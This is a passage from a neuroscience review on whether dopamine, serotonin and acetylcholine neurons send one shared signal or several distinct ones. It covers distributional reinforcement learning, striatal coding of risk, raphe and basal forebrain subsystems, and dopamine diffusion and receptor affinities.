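Distributional learning makes a more specific prediction. A neuron whose firing rises steeply above its reversal point and falls gently below it should have a high reversal point, because the balance between the two rates determines where a learner settles. Dabney and colleagues measured the two slopes and found this relationship, which rules out several simpler explanations. For example, if each neuron had a fixed bias and its firing levelled off at high rates, noise could make the reversal points look different, but neurons with relatively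 steep positive slopes would then tend to have lower reversal points.

An artefact could still produce the predicted relationship. If a neuron's responses level off for large drops, the drops above a high reversal point fall on the steep early part of the curve, and a straight line fitted to them will look steep. Dabney and colleagues therefore refitted the data with a curve that levels off and found a correlation of 0.41, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

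Eshel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the same recordings largely because they used a different time window. They averaged firing over the first 600 milliseconds after the reward. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200, when the neurons respond to the click of the water valve whatever the drop size. One shared response curve accounts for 80% of the variance in the full window but only 40% in the later one. Leaving out the click response makes sense for finding reversal points, because that response hides decreases in firing. But the drop from 80% to 40% exaggerates the real diversity, because removing a large common response also makes noise a larger share of the remaining variance. And the striatum receives the whole response, including the response to the click.

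Finally, Dabney and colleagues tried to reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. They treated each neuron's reversal point as an expectile, calculated its τ from the two slopes, and searched for the distribution that best fitted these values. The result shared several peaks with the actual distribution of drop sizes the mice had received. A simulation of ordinary TD learning did not produce these peaks, and shifting the values of τ made the match worse.

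They also recovered roughly the right chances of reward in the odour task, but that result is weaker evidence because the calculation relied on part of the theory it appears to confirm. They couldn't measure slopes in that task, so they estimated each neuron's τ from its response to the 50% odour, using the relationship they had found in the other task.

Related patterns appear outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that single neurons in the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, varied in their reversal points, and that this variation was linked to variation in their slopes. The neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. This finding tests the learning rule more directly than Dabney's data do, because Dabney's mice had already learned their tasks.

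### Does the striatum store the risk?

If dopamine teaches the brain about whole distributions, the neurons that learn from it should store them. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mice. Two odours led to nothing, two led to a 4-microlitre drop of water, and two led to either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal odds. The last four odours had the same average reward, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of each. But in a distributional learner, predictors with a τ of 0.8 and 0.2 would both value the certain drop at 4, while the first would value the gamble at 5.2 and the second at 2.8.

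In a preprint posted in January 2024, Lowet and colleagues reported recordings from 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. Activity was more similar for two odours that predicted the same reward distribution than for one that predicted a guaranteed reward and one that predicted a gamble. A decoder trained to distinguish one guaranteed-reward odour from one gamble odour also distinguished the other such pair better than chance, so smell alone did not explain the difference.

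The signal for risk was much smaller than the signal for average reward. The main pattern of population activity, which separated rewarded from unrewarded odours, accounted for 73% of the variation between odours. The next pattern, which separated guaranteed rewards from gambles, accounted for 10%. Fewer individual neurons were tuned to risk than the neurons' ordinary responses to odours would predict, so the evidence for a risk signal comes from the population as a whole.

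In five mice, Lowet and colleagues used a toxin before training to destroy dopamine neurons that supply the lower outer striatum on one side of the brain. Afterwards, striatal neurons on that side still separated rewarded from unrewarded odours, but they separated guaranteed rewards from gambles less well than those on the other side. This suggests that dopamine helps the striatum to learn about risk. But the striatum is also thought to use dopamine to learn average rewards, so it is odd that its neurons could still separate rewarded from unrewarded odours. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, that information may have arrived from the healthy side or, more radically, that learning the average may not require dopamine.

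Their model assigns the two halves of the distribution to the two main types of striatal cell. Cells with D1 receptors learn more from positive errors, so their predictions become optimistic, while cells with D2 receptors learn more from negative errors, so theirs become pessimistic. In the example above, the D1 cells' response to the gamble should therefore differ more from their response to nothing than their response to the certain drop does (5.2 against 4). For the D2 cells, it should differ less (2.8 against 4). Calcium imaging of 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells showed both patterns.

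In another 25 mice, exciting or silencing one of the cell types changed anticipatory licking much as the model predicted. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the striatum stores more than the mean reward, but weaker evidence that dopamine neurons send it different signals, because the receptors could create some of the difference between D1 and D2 cells.

### How much and how soon

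Rewards vary in delay as well as size. In Doya's proposal, a single discount factor γ applies to the whole learner. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 in two steps' time is worth 0.81, the same as an immediate reward of 0.81. A second neuron with a γ of 0.5 would respond differently to the two, because the delayed reward would be worth only 0.25 and the immediate one still 0.81. A population with varied discount factors can therefore represent both how large a reward will be and when it will come.

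Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combined this idea with distributional learning. Mice smelled odours that predicted rewards of particular sizes or delays. The Champalimaud Foundation, where most of the team works, reports in *Many Possible Futures* (2025) that some dopamine neurons gave more weight to immediate rewards and others to delayed ones. Separately, some neurons' predictions of reward size were more optimistic and others' more pessimistic. The population's activity could predict how the mice behaved while waiting.

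When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to delayed rewards, but the more optimistic neurons stayed more optimistic than the rest. Dabney and colleagues had predicted that this ranking would persist from task to task, so the result supports their view that optimism is a lasting property of a neuron.

Sousa and colleagues report 43 optotagged neurons from six mice. A joint map needs neurons with many combinations of optimism and patience. Even a coarse grid with five levels of each has 25 combinations, which leaves fewer than two recorded neurons per combination on average. The data show that the neurons vary in both ways more convincingly than they show how completely the brain maps possible rewards.

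In a companion paper in *Nature*, Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) also reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates. A neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another, which suggests that the discount rate, too, is a lasting property of the neuron.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) used the same general idea earlier in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelling an animal as a set of small learners with different discount factors (γ). Together, the learners produce hyperbolic discounting, in which the first short delay reduces a reward's value by a larger percentage than the same delay added later. If half the learners have a γ of 0.9 and half 0.5, the first step of delay removes 30% of a reward's average worth, but the eleventh removes only about 10% of what is left. With a single γ,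 the percentage would be the same at every step.

Differences in reward time horizon may also depend on location in the brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that dopamine in different parts of the rat striatum reflects different time horizons. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* (Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar dependence on location among probable dopamine neurons in monkeys. This variation is easy to deliver because each region only has to receive a signal with its own time horizon.

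### Variety without a distribution

Diverse reversal points don't by themselves show that the brain is learning a distribution. Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma (2024) derived similar diversity from efficient coding, the principle that neurons should use their limited range of firing to convey as much information as possible. If every neuron responded to the same range of rewards, much of their firing would be redundant. A more efficient population spreads its thresholds across the rewards that occur, and responds more steeply when those rewards lie close together. On this account, dopamine neurons differ because this lets them encode the present reward precisely, which is useful even if the brain learns only a mean.

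Some evidence suggests that dopamine responses adapt in this way. Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, scanned people as they predicted rewards. Midbrain responses rose more steeply with the prediction error when the rewards varied less. The basic distributional model doesn't explain this, but it is easy to extend, because doubling both a neuron's positive and negative slopes leaves τ and the resting point unchanged.

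*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022), by Kenway Louie, one of Sousa's co-authors, proposes normalisation as another source of variety. Normalisation divides a neuron's response to an input by a term that grows with the input, so the response curve bends. Suppose a neuron's response to a reward r is r/(r + 5). For the gamble between 0 and 10, the responses are 0 and 0.67, which average 0.33. A reward of 2.5 produces that same response, so the neuron reverses at 2.5 and looks pessimistic, although it uses one learning rate for all errors. A neuron with the response r²/(r² + 100), which starts flat and then steepens, reverses at 5.8 and looks optimistic.

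Louie presents normalisation as a way for the brain to produce distributional learning, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But if the bend in the curve fully explains the results, a neuron's optimism isn't a fixed trait. Dabney and colleagues tested for curvature after rescaling the drop sizes to remove the curvature common to all the neurons, and only 6 of 79 tests favoured a curve over a straight line. That makes strong bends in individual neurons unlikely, although noisy responses could hide mild ones.

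Raising both outcomes of the gamble would help tell the two apart. A learner with fixed rates that settles at 2.5 for a gamble between 0 and 10 should settle at 42.5 for one between 40 and 50, still a quarter of the way up. The neuron with the response r/(r + 5) would settle at 44.5, almost halfway, because its curve is nearly straight over that range. The test works only if the curve doesn't adapt to the new rewards, so experimenters would have to follow the same neurons before, during and after the change.

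Separating distributional learning from efficient coding is harder, because the learning rule that Schütt and colleagues derived for a neuron's threshold closely resembles the distributional one. The two theories differ most clearly in what the rest of the brain learns. If experimenters stimulated only the optimistic dopamine neurons, distributional learning predicts that the highest estimates would rise while the lowest did not change, so the animal would come to expect more variable rewards. If the varied neurons instead all update a single estimate of the mean, stimulation would raise that estimate without increasing the expected spread. Dabney and colleagues suggested an experiment of this kind that would measure the animal's sensitivity to risk.

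### Can the channels stay separate?

Distributional learning requires optimistic errors to reach optimistic learners and pessimistic errors to reach pessimistic ones. Suppose two dopamine neurons, with τ at 0.8 and 0.2, are each paired with their own learner. If their signals mix completely, both learners receive the same correction every time. If the learners also start from the same estimate, both settle at 5 for the gamble between 0 and 10, so they learn only its mean.

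Partial mixing does much less damage. Suppose each learner gets 75% of its signal from its own dopamine neuron and 25% from the other one. If each dopamine neuron still compares the reward with its own learner's estimate, the two estimates end up at 8 and 2 as before, but the gap between them opens half as fast as it would without mixing. With a 51 to 49 mix, it opens a fiftieth as fast. Dabney and colleagues found in larger simulations that distributional learning still worked with considerable mixing, as long as the learners projected back to roughly the part of the midbrain that their signals came from.

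Mixing in the real brain could be severe. If half of all dopamine neurons are optimistic and half pessimistic, and 100 chosen at random influence each striatal neuron, a striatal neuron typically gets about a 55 to 45 blend. The gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates would then grow a tenth as fast as it would without mixing, and random wiring would not reliably send the matching estimates back to each dopamine neuron. The brain would need more orderly connections. Lowet and colleagues suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons form one loop with D1 cells and another with D2 cells, but anatomists still need to test this prediction.

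A brain might also store risk without separate channels. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes an earlier model in which D1 and D2 pathways together learn the mean and spread of rewards. If all cells receive the same error, measured from the mean of 5, the gamble gives errors of +5 and −5. Cells that average only the positive errors, counting the others as zero, settle at 2.5, and so do cells that average only the size of the negative errors. These two values add up to 5, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. For a guaranteed reward of 5, they would add up to 0. The striatum could therefore learn about risk from an error broadcast identically to every cell, though not the full shape of the distribution.

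*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* compares the two arrangements in simulations, one with a single error based on the combined D1 and D2 values and the other with a separate error for each pathway. All dopamine neurons should reverse at the same reward if there is a single error, but if the errors are separate, neurons that send errors to D1 cells should reverse at larger rewards than those that send them to D2 cells. The spread of reversal points in Dabney's data favours separate errors, but nobody knew where those neurons projected.

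Matias (2025), in *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, reports recordings from dopamine neurons with known targets. Those that signalled only RPE projected to the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens and broadly across the striatum, and their responses varied as a quantile-like code would require. This is a conference abstract without neuron counts, so it is weak evidence for now. If the finding is right, optimistic and pessimistic signals both reach most of the striatum. D1 and D2 cells lie side by side there, so any separation of the two signals would have to occur between neighbouring cells, and it would fail if dopamine from the two kinds of axon mixed before reaching them.

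## Are serotonin and acetylcholine each one system or several?

For years, some scientists found that serotonin promotes pleasure, while others found that it increases anxiety and suppresses movement (Stanford University, 2018). These findings would be hard to reconcile if serotonin were a single broadcast, but if serotonin neurons form several systems, the laboratories could each have been right about the neurons they studied.

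Only about one in 200,000 neurons in the human central nervous system is a serotonin neuron, according to *Single-cell transcriptomes and whole-brain projections of serotonin neurons*. The forebrain gets most of its serotonin from the dorsal raphe nucleus and some from the smaller median raphe nucleus. In a mouse, the dorsal raphe has about 9,000 serotonin neurons. Ohmura and Nagayasu (2025), in *Functional Diversity of Serotonin Neurons in the Dorsal and Median Raphe Nuclei*, counted 3,310 publications on the dorsal raphe and 571 on the median raphe. They object that researchers often study only the dorsal raphe and then draw conclusions about the whole system.

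### Where serotonin axons go

Ren, Friedmann and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomically Defined and Functionally Distinct Dorsal Raphe Serotonin Sub-systems*, compared dorsal raphe neurons that project to the amygdala with those that project to the frontal cortex. Both groups also send branches elsewhere, but to largely complementary parts of the brain. The two groups also receive their inputs in different proportions.

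Several of the same researchers later traced serotonin axons through the whole mouse brain. Song, Friedmann and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture of the Serotonergic Projectome in the Mouse Brain*, a preprint, sort the neurons of both raphe nuclei into five groups. Each group prefers one set of targets:

- the hippocampus
- the basal ganglia
- the cortex
- the middle of the interbrain, the region that contains the thalamus and hypothalamus
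- the brainstem and the outer thalamus.

The targets of each serotonin group tend to have related functions, even when they are far apart. In the locus coeruleus, by contrast, Su and colleagues found no evidence that single axons consistently link distant cortical areas with related functions. Some serotonin groups contain discrete subgroups, while in others the neurons vary continuously. A neuron that projects preferentially to one target can also supply others, as with the serotonin neuron mentioned earlier that supplied both the striatum and the prefrontal cortex.

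Gene expression alone doesn't settle how to divide serotonin neurons into subsystems. *Molecular and anatomical organization of the dorsal raphe nucleus* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define these subsystems, and that different serotonin neurons probably have overlapping axons even if they serve different sets of regions. Song and colleagues grouped neurons by where they project and found that each group has its own combination of genetic types. They could predict a neuron's group from its gene expression and position together.

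### Reward and punishment

Ren and colleagues also recorded the activity of their two groups of neurons. Both groups became more active when mice drank sugar water, but a mild foot shock raised activity in one and lowered it in the other. Because the two groups also project to different regions, this difference in activity is evidence for a targeted code.

Other recordings from the dorsal raphe give conflicting evidence on whether punishment activates serotonin neurons. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015), in *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, found that most optotagged neurons fired a burst after punishments, and a subset did so after cues that predicted reward. Many also changed their background firing for minutes at a time, depending on whether the mouse was in a run of rewarded or punished trials. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Serotonin neurons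 in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode reward signals*, reported that sugar, food, sex and social contact activated serotonin neurons, but foot shock and bitter quinine did not.

Results in *Single-cell activity and network properties of dorsal raphe nucleus serotonin neurons* (Paquelet, Carrión and colleagues, 2022) may explain part of this disagreement. The team attached tiny microscopes to the heads of mice and imaged calcium in more than 2,000 serotonin neurons. In 10 mice, 59% of 310 neurons became more active during drinking and only 7% became less active. In 8 mice, 45% of 185 neurons responded to foot shock, but the combined response was large only for the first of ten shocks, and by the third there was little or no increase. Averaging over all ten could easily suggest that serotonin neurons do not respond to shocks. This decline would not explain the disagreement over quinine, to which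 the neurons in this study responded more than they did to plain water.

Paquelet and colleagues think that the neurons respond to anything emotionally important, good or bad. As this idea predicts, more neurons responded to a tone after it had come to signal a shock (66 of 207) than when it was neutral (9 of 171). However, most of the neurons that responded to the tone did not respond to the shock, so a single signal of importance can't fully explain the responses.

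Individual neurons were also selective. Paquelet and colleagues tracked the same neurons across situations and found 63 that responded to sugar water, foot shock or both. Only 19% of these responded to both, compared with about a third expected if the two responses were independent and as common as in the full samples. For most other pairs of situations, such as meeting a new mouse and receiving a shock, the overlap was about what would be expected by chance. Sugar water and shock therefore tend to activate different neurons, but the neurons don't divide into distinct classes.

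The same mixture appeared among neurons with known targets. Paquelet and colleagues imaged cells that project to the ventral tegmental area and cells that project to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region involved in anxiety. Only 2% of labelled cells projected to both. Both groups included cells with every type of response, but in different proportions. Sugar activated a larger share of the cells projecting to the ventral tegmental area. Shock, peering over the edge of a raised platform and meeting a strange mouse for the first time activated a larger share of those projecting to the bed nucleus.

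Two regions can receive different serotonin signals even if the same types of neurons supply both, as long as the proportions differ. If 60% of the neurons supplying one region respond to sugar and 30% of those supplying another do, all with equal strength, the first region gets twice the increase in serotonin. The evidence for this particular bias is limited, though, because the recordings from cells projecting to the bed nucleus came from two mice, with no more than 30 cells in any test.

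Serotonin in a target can change in the opposite direction from the activity of most cell bodies. According to a later account from Stanford University, Cardozo Pinto and colleagues recorded in the nucleus accumbens while mice learned that a tone and a flashing light meant a sweet reward. Dopamine rose at the reward and serotonin fell. Since sugar excited most of the neurons in Paquelet's study, the accumbens may get its serotonin from a minority that responds differently, or something may alter release locally. The two studies also used different tasks.

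*Topographically organized dorsal raphe activity modulates forebrain sensory-motor representations* reports that, in zebrafish recordings, the same sensory stimulus or movement excited some dorsal raphe axons in the forebrain and inhibited others, in an orderly spatial pattern.

### Opposite effects on behaviour

Ren and colleagues manipulated their two groups and found that the neurons projecting to the amygdala promote anxiety, while those projecting to the frontal cortex promote active coping, meaning that the animal keeps trying to deal with a challenge. Unlike Hirschberg's experiment on noradrenaline, this one included recordings showing that the two groups respond differently to foot shock even when the experimenter isn't manipulating them.

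When Song and colleagues removed serotonin from one projection at a time, the mice's behaviour changed differently depending on the projection. Removal shows what a pathway normally contributes, so it is a useful complement to strong stimulation, which shows what the pathway can do.

The dorsal and median raphe nuclei also seem to affect behavior in opposite ways. Ohmura and Nagayasu review experiments in which activating dorsal raphe serotonin neurons, particularly those projecting to the ventral tegmental area, was rewarding. Activating serotonin neurons in the median raphe made animals anxious, caused them to avoid places and weakened their responses to reward. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes a direct comparison in which manipulating the two nuclei also had opposing effects.

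The median raphe may look more uniform than it is because far fewer people have studied it, as Ohmura and Nagayasu acknowledge. They also warn that artificial stimulation may not reproduce the neurons' natural activity. But the contrast between the two nuclei could matter for treatment, because common antidepressants raise serotonin regardless of its source, and their effects through one nucleus could partly cancel their effects through the other. Ohmura and Nagayasu suggest that this may be why the drugs help some patients and not others, and why they sometimes increase anxiety at first.

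The same serotonin neurons can have opposite effects in different circumstances, so opposite effects don't always require separate systems. Stimulating dorsal raphe serotonin neurons suppresses a mouse's movement under low or moderate threat but makes it flee under high threat. Some of the old contradictions may have arisen because some laboratories tested their animals in more frightening places than others.

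### One value signal behind many responses

Harkin, Grossman and colleagues, in *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, argue that much of the apparent variety comes from a single quantity. They propose that serotonin neurons signal value, but in a predictive form that emphasises changes. A simplified version shows how this could make the same neuron respond to both rewards and punishments. Let firing, relative to its resting rate, follow

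s(t) = V(t) + k[V(t) − V(t−1)]

where V is value and k is the weight on its latest change. Let k be 2, ignore discounting, and count a drop of water as +1 and an air puff as −1. The signal is then:

| | Cue | Wait | Outcome | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water after a cue | +3 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Water without a cue | 0 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| Air puff after a cue | −3 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Air puff without a cue | 0 | 0 | −3 | +2 |

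Neurons burst when an air puff ends because the animal can then expect better outcomes. Neurons that fire slowly at rest can't reduce their firing much in response to negative values, so an experimenter would mostly see increases after both water and air puffs. Surprise makes the response to water larger (+3 instead of +1) but doesn't change the burst after an air puff. Because V itself is part of the signal, background firing would shift during long runs of good or bad trials, as it did in many of the neurons Cohen recorded.

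This account makes one population's responses less puzzling, and it is simpler than having separate signals for reward, surprise and punishment. It also shows that a neuron can respond to both good and bad events without signalling importance. But *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* reports a fibre photometry result that may be harder to explain this way, in which a population of dorsal raphe neurons responded to both positive and negative prediction errors. If a negative error arises only because expected water fails to come, value falls from 1 to 0, and the simplified formula gives a dip and no burst.

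The proposal also doesn't imply a broadcast. Suppose the neurons projecting to one region have a k of 0 and those projecting to another have a k of 2. During and just after a shock, the first group would only decrease its firing, while the second would end with a burst. A slow calcium measurement could then show opposite responses, as in Ren's two groups, even though both groups calculate their signals from the same value. V and its latest change would be enough to describe every neuron, so the targets would receive at most two independent numbers.

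That would be a much simpler code than five groups with unrelated messages. To test it, researchers could record Ren's two groups during shocks of different lengths. If the groups differ only in k, the timing of the burst should shift with the end of the shock. If one group responds directly to pain, its activity should begin with the shock and the later burst should add little. Neither result would explain why Paquelet's neurons so often responded to sugar or shock but not both, unless k also varied widely among neighbours.

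### Overlapping pools of acetylcholine neurons

Anatomists long described the basal forebrain's projections to the cortex as diffuse, with good reason. The acetylcholine neurons are scattered. Neighbouring cells can project to distant parts of the cortex even though their dendrites overlap and could easily receive similar input. Early chemical measurements also found no difference in acetylcholine between cortical regions during various behaviours.

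Zaborszky, Varsanyi and colleagues (2024), in *Functional architecture of the forebrain cholinergic system in rodents*, looked for hidden order by combining data from 73 rat brains. They had injected tracers into the cortex and other targets to label the acetylcholine neurons projecting there. They placed all 5,674 labelled neurons in one three-dimensional map, drew a sphere of radius 0.3 mm around each, and counted how many cells inside it projected to each of 30 targets. If neurons for two targets tend to occur in the same spheres, the counts for those targets are highly correlated.

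The targets fell into three networks, which Zaborszky and colleagues named after their main senses: touch and movement, vision, and hearing. The networks also include areas that don't belong to a single sense, with the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus in the visual network and the amygdala in the auditory one. The distance between two targets in the cortex correlated only weakly (0.25 overall) with the distance between the basal forebrain neurons that project to them.

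Within each network, the pools of neurons overlap, and any small part of the basal forebrain contains neurons that project to different targets. But few cells contained both of the tracers injected into a rat, so the overlapping pools are mostly mixtures of neurons with different targets, not neurons that each project everywhere.

A typical rat received only two tracers, so most of the neighbours in a sphere on the combined map came from different animals. Small errors in aligning the brains could therefore blur the borders between pools. Such errors are less likely to create three networks that match related cortical functions. Even so, the networks show only that activity in one part of the basal forebrain would affect some cortical areas more than others.

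The division is sharper between neurons whose targets are less closely connected. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-brain mapping of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons*, injected one tracer into the anterior cingulate cortex of 12 mice and another into the basolateral amygdala. The labelled cells lay side by side in many places, but no subregion had an average overlap above 1.3%. The same method gave overlaps of 6 to 25% for the cingulate and motor cortex, so a failure to label cells twice does not by itself explain the low figure for the amygdala.

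The cingulate group sent 79% of its axons to the cortex. The amygdala group sent most of its axons to the striatum and pallidum, which are parts of the basal ganglia, and to the amygdala and nearby structures. The two groups also get excitatory input from partly different regions, such as the midbrain and hypothalamus for the cingulate group and the thalamus for the amygdala group. Both receive inhibitory input from the striatum, pallidum and hypothalamus. With this arrangement, one group could become active alone, and a strong inhibitory signal could quiet both.

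### How acetylcholine neurons fire

In brain slices, Chen and colleagues found that some neurons kept firing under a steady current, while others fired a few impulses and then stopped. The second pattern occurred in 20 of 40 cingulate-projecting neurons and 20 of 26 amygdala-projecting neurons, so the two populations differed in proportion, but each contained both kinds. The two kinds of neuron could turn the same input into different output, but slice recordings can't show what input they get in a behaving animal.

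Laszlovszky and colleagues (2020) recorded two types of acetylcholine neuron in behaving mice, one that fires in bursts and one that fires single impulses at regular intervals. Both types signalled reward and punishment, the bursting cells by firing bursts together and the regular cells by each firing a precisely timed single impulse. But in a sound-detection task, how closely the bursting cells kept time with the auditory cortex predicted when the mouse would respond, while the regular cells' link with the cortex after a sound predicted whether it would respond correctly. These correlations don't show that either type caused the behaviour.

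Recordings from two places at once give better evidence that location matters. Robert and colleagues (2021) recorded acetylcholine neurons at the front and back of the basal forebrain in the same mice while the animals learned. Neurons in both places responded weakly to lights and to expected rewards. Those at the front responded more when a reward failed to come and followed pupil size more closely. Those at the back responded more to sounds and punishments, and their responses to cues for punishment grew with learning. The two groups therefore differ in what drives them, but the recordings did not show which of these differences the mice used.

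In the cortex, Lohani and colleagues (2022) imaged acetylcholine over most of the upper surface and found that its pattern changed across space and time as mice became aroused or moved. Collins and colleagues imaged the axons that release it and saw a strong common signal in similar conditions. Both results can be right, because a signal may rise everywhere but earlier or further in some areas.

### Separate cells for two smells

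The clearest evidence for separate groups of acetylcholine cells comes from the ventral pallidum, part of the basal forebrain. In the preprint *Distinct subpopulations of ventral pallidal cholinergic projection neurons encode valence* (Kim, Ananth and colleagues, 2023), mice approached the smell of 2-phenylethanol and avoided that of mountain lion urine. Fibre photometry showed that acetylcholine neurons became more active during both smells. On its own, this rise could be a common signal that something important was present.

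Kim and colleagues then marked the neurons that were active during one smell and, a day later, presented either the same smell or the other one. Each smell activated about 20% of the acetylcholine neurons. Virtually all the marked neurons became active again when the smell was the same, and essentially none did when it changed. If the two smells activated independent sets of neurons, about 20% of the marked neurons should have responded to the second smell by chance. Another marking method gave the same result.

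The two sets of cells were intermingled, but differed in shape, excitability and projections to the amygdala. Silencing the cells that had responded to the pleasant smell made mice avoid it, but silencing those that had responded to the urine left the mice avoiding it as before. The urine-responsive cells may support something the test didn't measure, such as memory, or other neurons may be enough to produce avoidance.

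Kim and colleagues conclude that the cells encode whether a smell is good or bad, but they tested only one smell of each kind, so the cells might instead encode which smell it is. If a second pleasant smell activated the same cells as 2-phenylethanol, that would suggest the cells encode pleasantness. Pairing 2-phenylethanol with shocks would be a stronger test, because it would change the smell's meaning but not its identity.

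### The four systems compared

The evidence so far looks like this:

| | Wiring | Firing | Shown to affect behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Partly distinct neurons for different parts of the striatum | Widely shared response to reward, but actions and threats in the tail of the striatum | Dopamine in the tail reinforces actions, whatever their reward |
| Noradrenaline | Gradient from neurons for the forebrain to neurons for the spinal cord | Shared response to a go cue, but different responses to outcomes | Separate pathways promote fear or extinction, and pain relief or anxiety |
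| Serotonin | Five groups, some with graded variation inside | Shared response to sugar in Ren's two groups, opposite responses to shock | Separate pathways promote anxiety or active coping |
| Acetylcholine | Overlapping pools for functionally related areas | Shared changes with movement and arousal, but different responses to outcomes | One set of cells supports approach to a pleasant smell |

The differences in the last column are not equally well supported. Ren and colleagues traced, recorded and manipulated the same two groups of serotonin neurons, so each group's wiring can be linked to its firing and effects. For acetylcholine in the cortex, the evidence comes from different neurons in different experiments. Nobody in these experiments recorded one of Zaborszky's networks during learning and then silenced it alone. Such an experiment could show whether the cortex uses the separation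 that the wiring makes possible.

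## Can the receiving cells turn one shared signal into many messages?

A receiving cell can respond only to the molecules that reach its receptors, however the dopamine neurons fire. Signals from different neurons may mix before they reach the cell, which would undermine Lowet's proposal that D1 and D2 cells learn from separate groups of dopamine neurons. Receiving cells could also turn a perfectly uniform broadcast into different messages by responding to the same dopamine in different ways.

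### From vesicle to receptor

A varicosity stores dopamine in vesicles, tiny sacs that can fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty when an impulse arrives. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) estimates that a vesicle holds between a few thousand and tens of thousands of dopamine molecules. The dopamine concentration where the vesicle opens must reach hundreds of millimolar, but it probably drops to nanomolar levels within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. One nanomolar (nM) is about 0.6 molecules per cubic micrometre.

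Wiencke, Horstmann and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine release, diffusion and uptake*, simulated the release of 3,000 dopamine molecules into a synaptic cleft, the narrow gap between two cells. More than 97% of them left the cleft within 0.25 milliseconds. Even very strong reuptake at the releasing terminal could not keep the dopamine in the cleft. Dopamine stayed above 1,000 nM for 2 milliseconds and up to 1.1 micrometres away, and above 100 nM for 8 milliseconds and up to 2.3 micrometres away. After 19 milliseconds it was below 10 nM.

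Reuptake matters more over longer times and distances. Transporters in the membranes of dopamine axons pump dopamine back in. Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum*, model the rate of removal as

V × C/(K + C)

where C is the concentration of dopamine, V is 6,000 nM per second in the upper striatum, and K is 210 nM. When C is far below 210 nM, this removes half the dopamine every 24 milliseconds. A molecule typically diffuses about 7 micrometres in that time. In the lower striatum, where V is only a third as high, the half-life is 73 milliseconds and the distance about 12 micrometres.

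The number of molecules also limits how far one vesicle can act. Extracellular fluid fills about 21% of the tissue, so even without reuptake, 3,000 molecules can produce a concentration of 10 nM throughout a sphere with a radius of at most 8 micrometres.

Volume transmission is signalling by molecules that diffuse from the release site to receptors at a distance. These distances show that it differs from a broadcast, though people often treat the two as the same. Diffusion can blur the signals that two neighbouring cells receive, but it can't carry dopamine from the striatum to the amygdala. Whether those two regions receive the same signal therefore depends on the axons that supply them.

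### How receptors divide the signal

D1 receptors mostly raise cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside the cell, and D2 receptors mostly lower it. Cyclic AMP activates the enzyme PKA, which helps change synapses, so the same dopamine can have opposite effects on cells with D1 receptors and cells with D2 receptors.

The two receptors may also respond to different concentrations. At a steady concentration C, the share of receptors that have dopamine bound to them is

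C/(K + C)

which is the formula used in *Heterogeneities in Axonal Structure and Transporter Distribution Lower Dopamine Reuptake Efficiency*. K is now the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, so a receptor with a low K has a high affinity for dopamine. According to Özçete and colleagues, early studies put K at about 25 nM for D2 receptors and 1,000 nM for D1 receptors.

For the resting concentration, take 10 nM, roughly the average in Ejdrup's simulation of the upper striatum. For a burst, take 1,000 nM, since *Computational models of dopamine release measured by fast scan cyclic voltammetry* describes bursts that briefly reach micromolar levels. Suppose that a pause in firing lowers dopamine to 2 nM. The shares of occupied receptors are then:

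| | D2 (K = 25 nM) | D1 (K = 1,000 nM) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2 nM | 7% | 0.2% |
| Rest, 10 nM | 29% | 1% |
| Burst, 1,000 nM | 98% | 50% |

A burst greatly changes the occupancy of both receptors, but a pause noticeably changes only that of D2. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* suggests on similar grounds that D2 cells may detect dips in dopamine that D1 cells miss. It cites evidence that dips raise PKA activity in D2 cells, while increases in dopamine don't seem to lower it. That would make sense if resting dopamine already kept PKA activity in these cells close to its minimum.

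### Disputed affinities

These calculations depend on the values of K, which researchers disagree about. Ejdrup and colleagues use 7 nM for D2, which raises its resting occupancy from 29% to 59%. Özçete and colleagues think both receptors may have a low affinity in the living brain. In brain slices, D2 receptors needed brief exposure to about 100,000 nM of dopamine to produce a rapid electrical response. If K were 1,000 nM for both receptors, the two columns of the table would be identical. D1 and D2 cells would still respond in opposite directions, but neither would be better at detecting dips.

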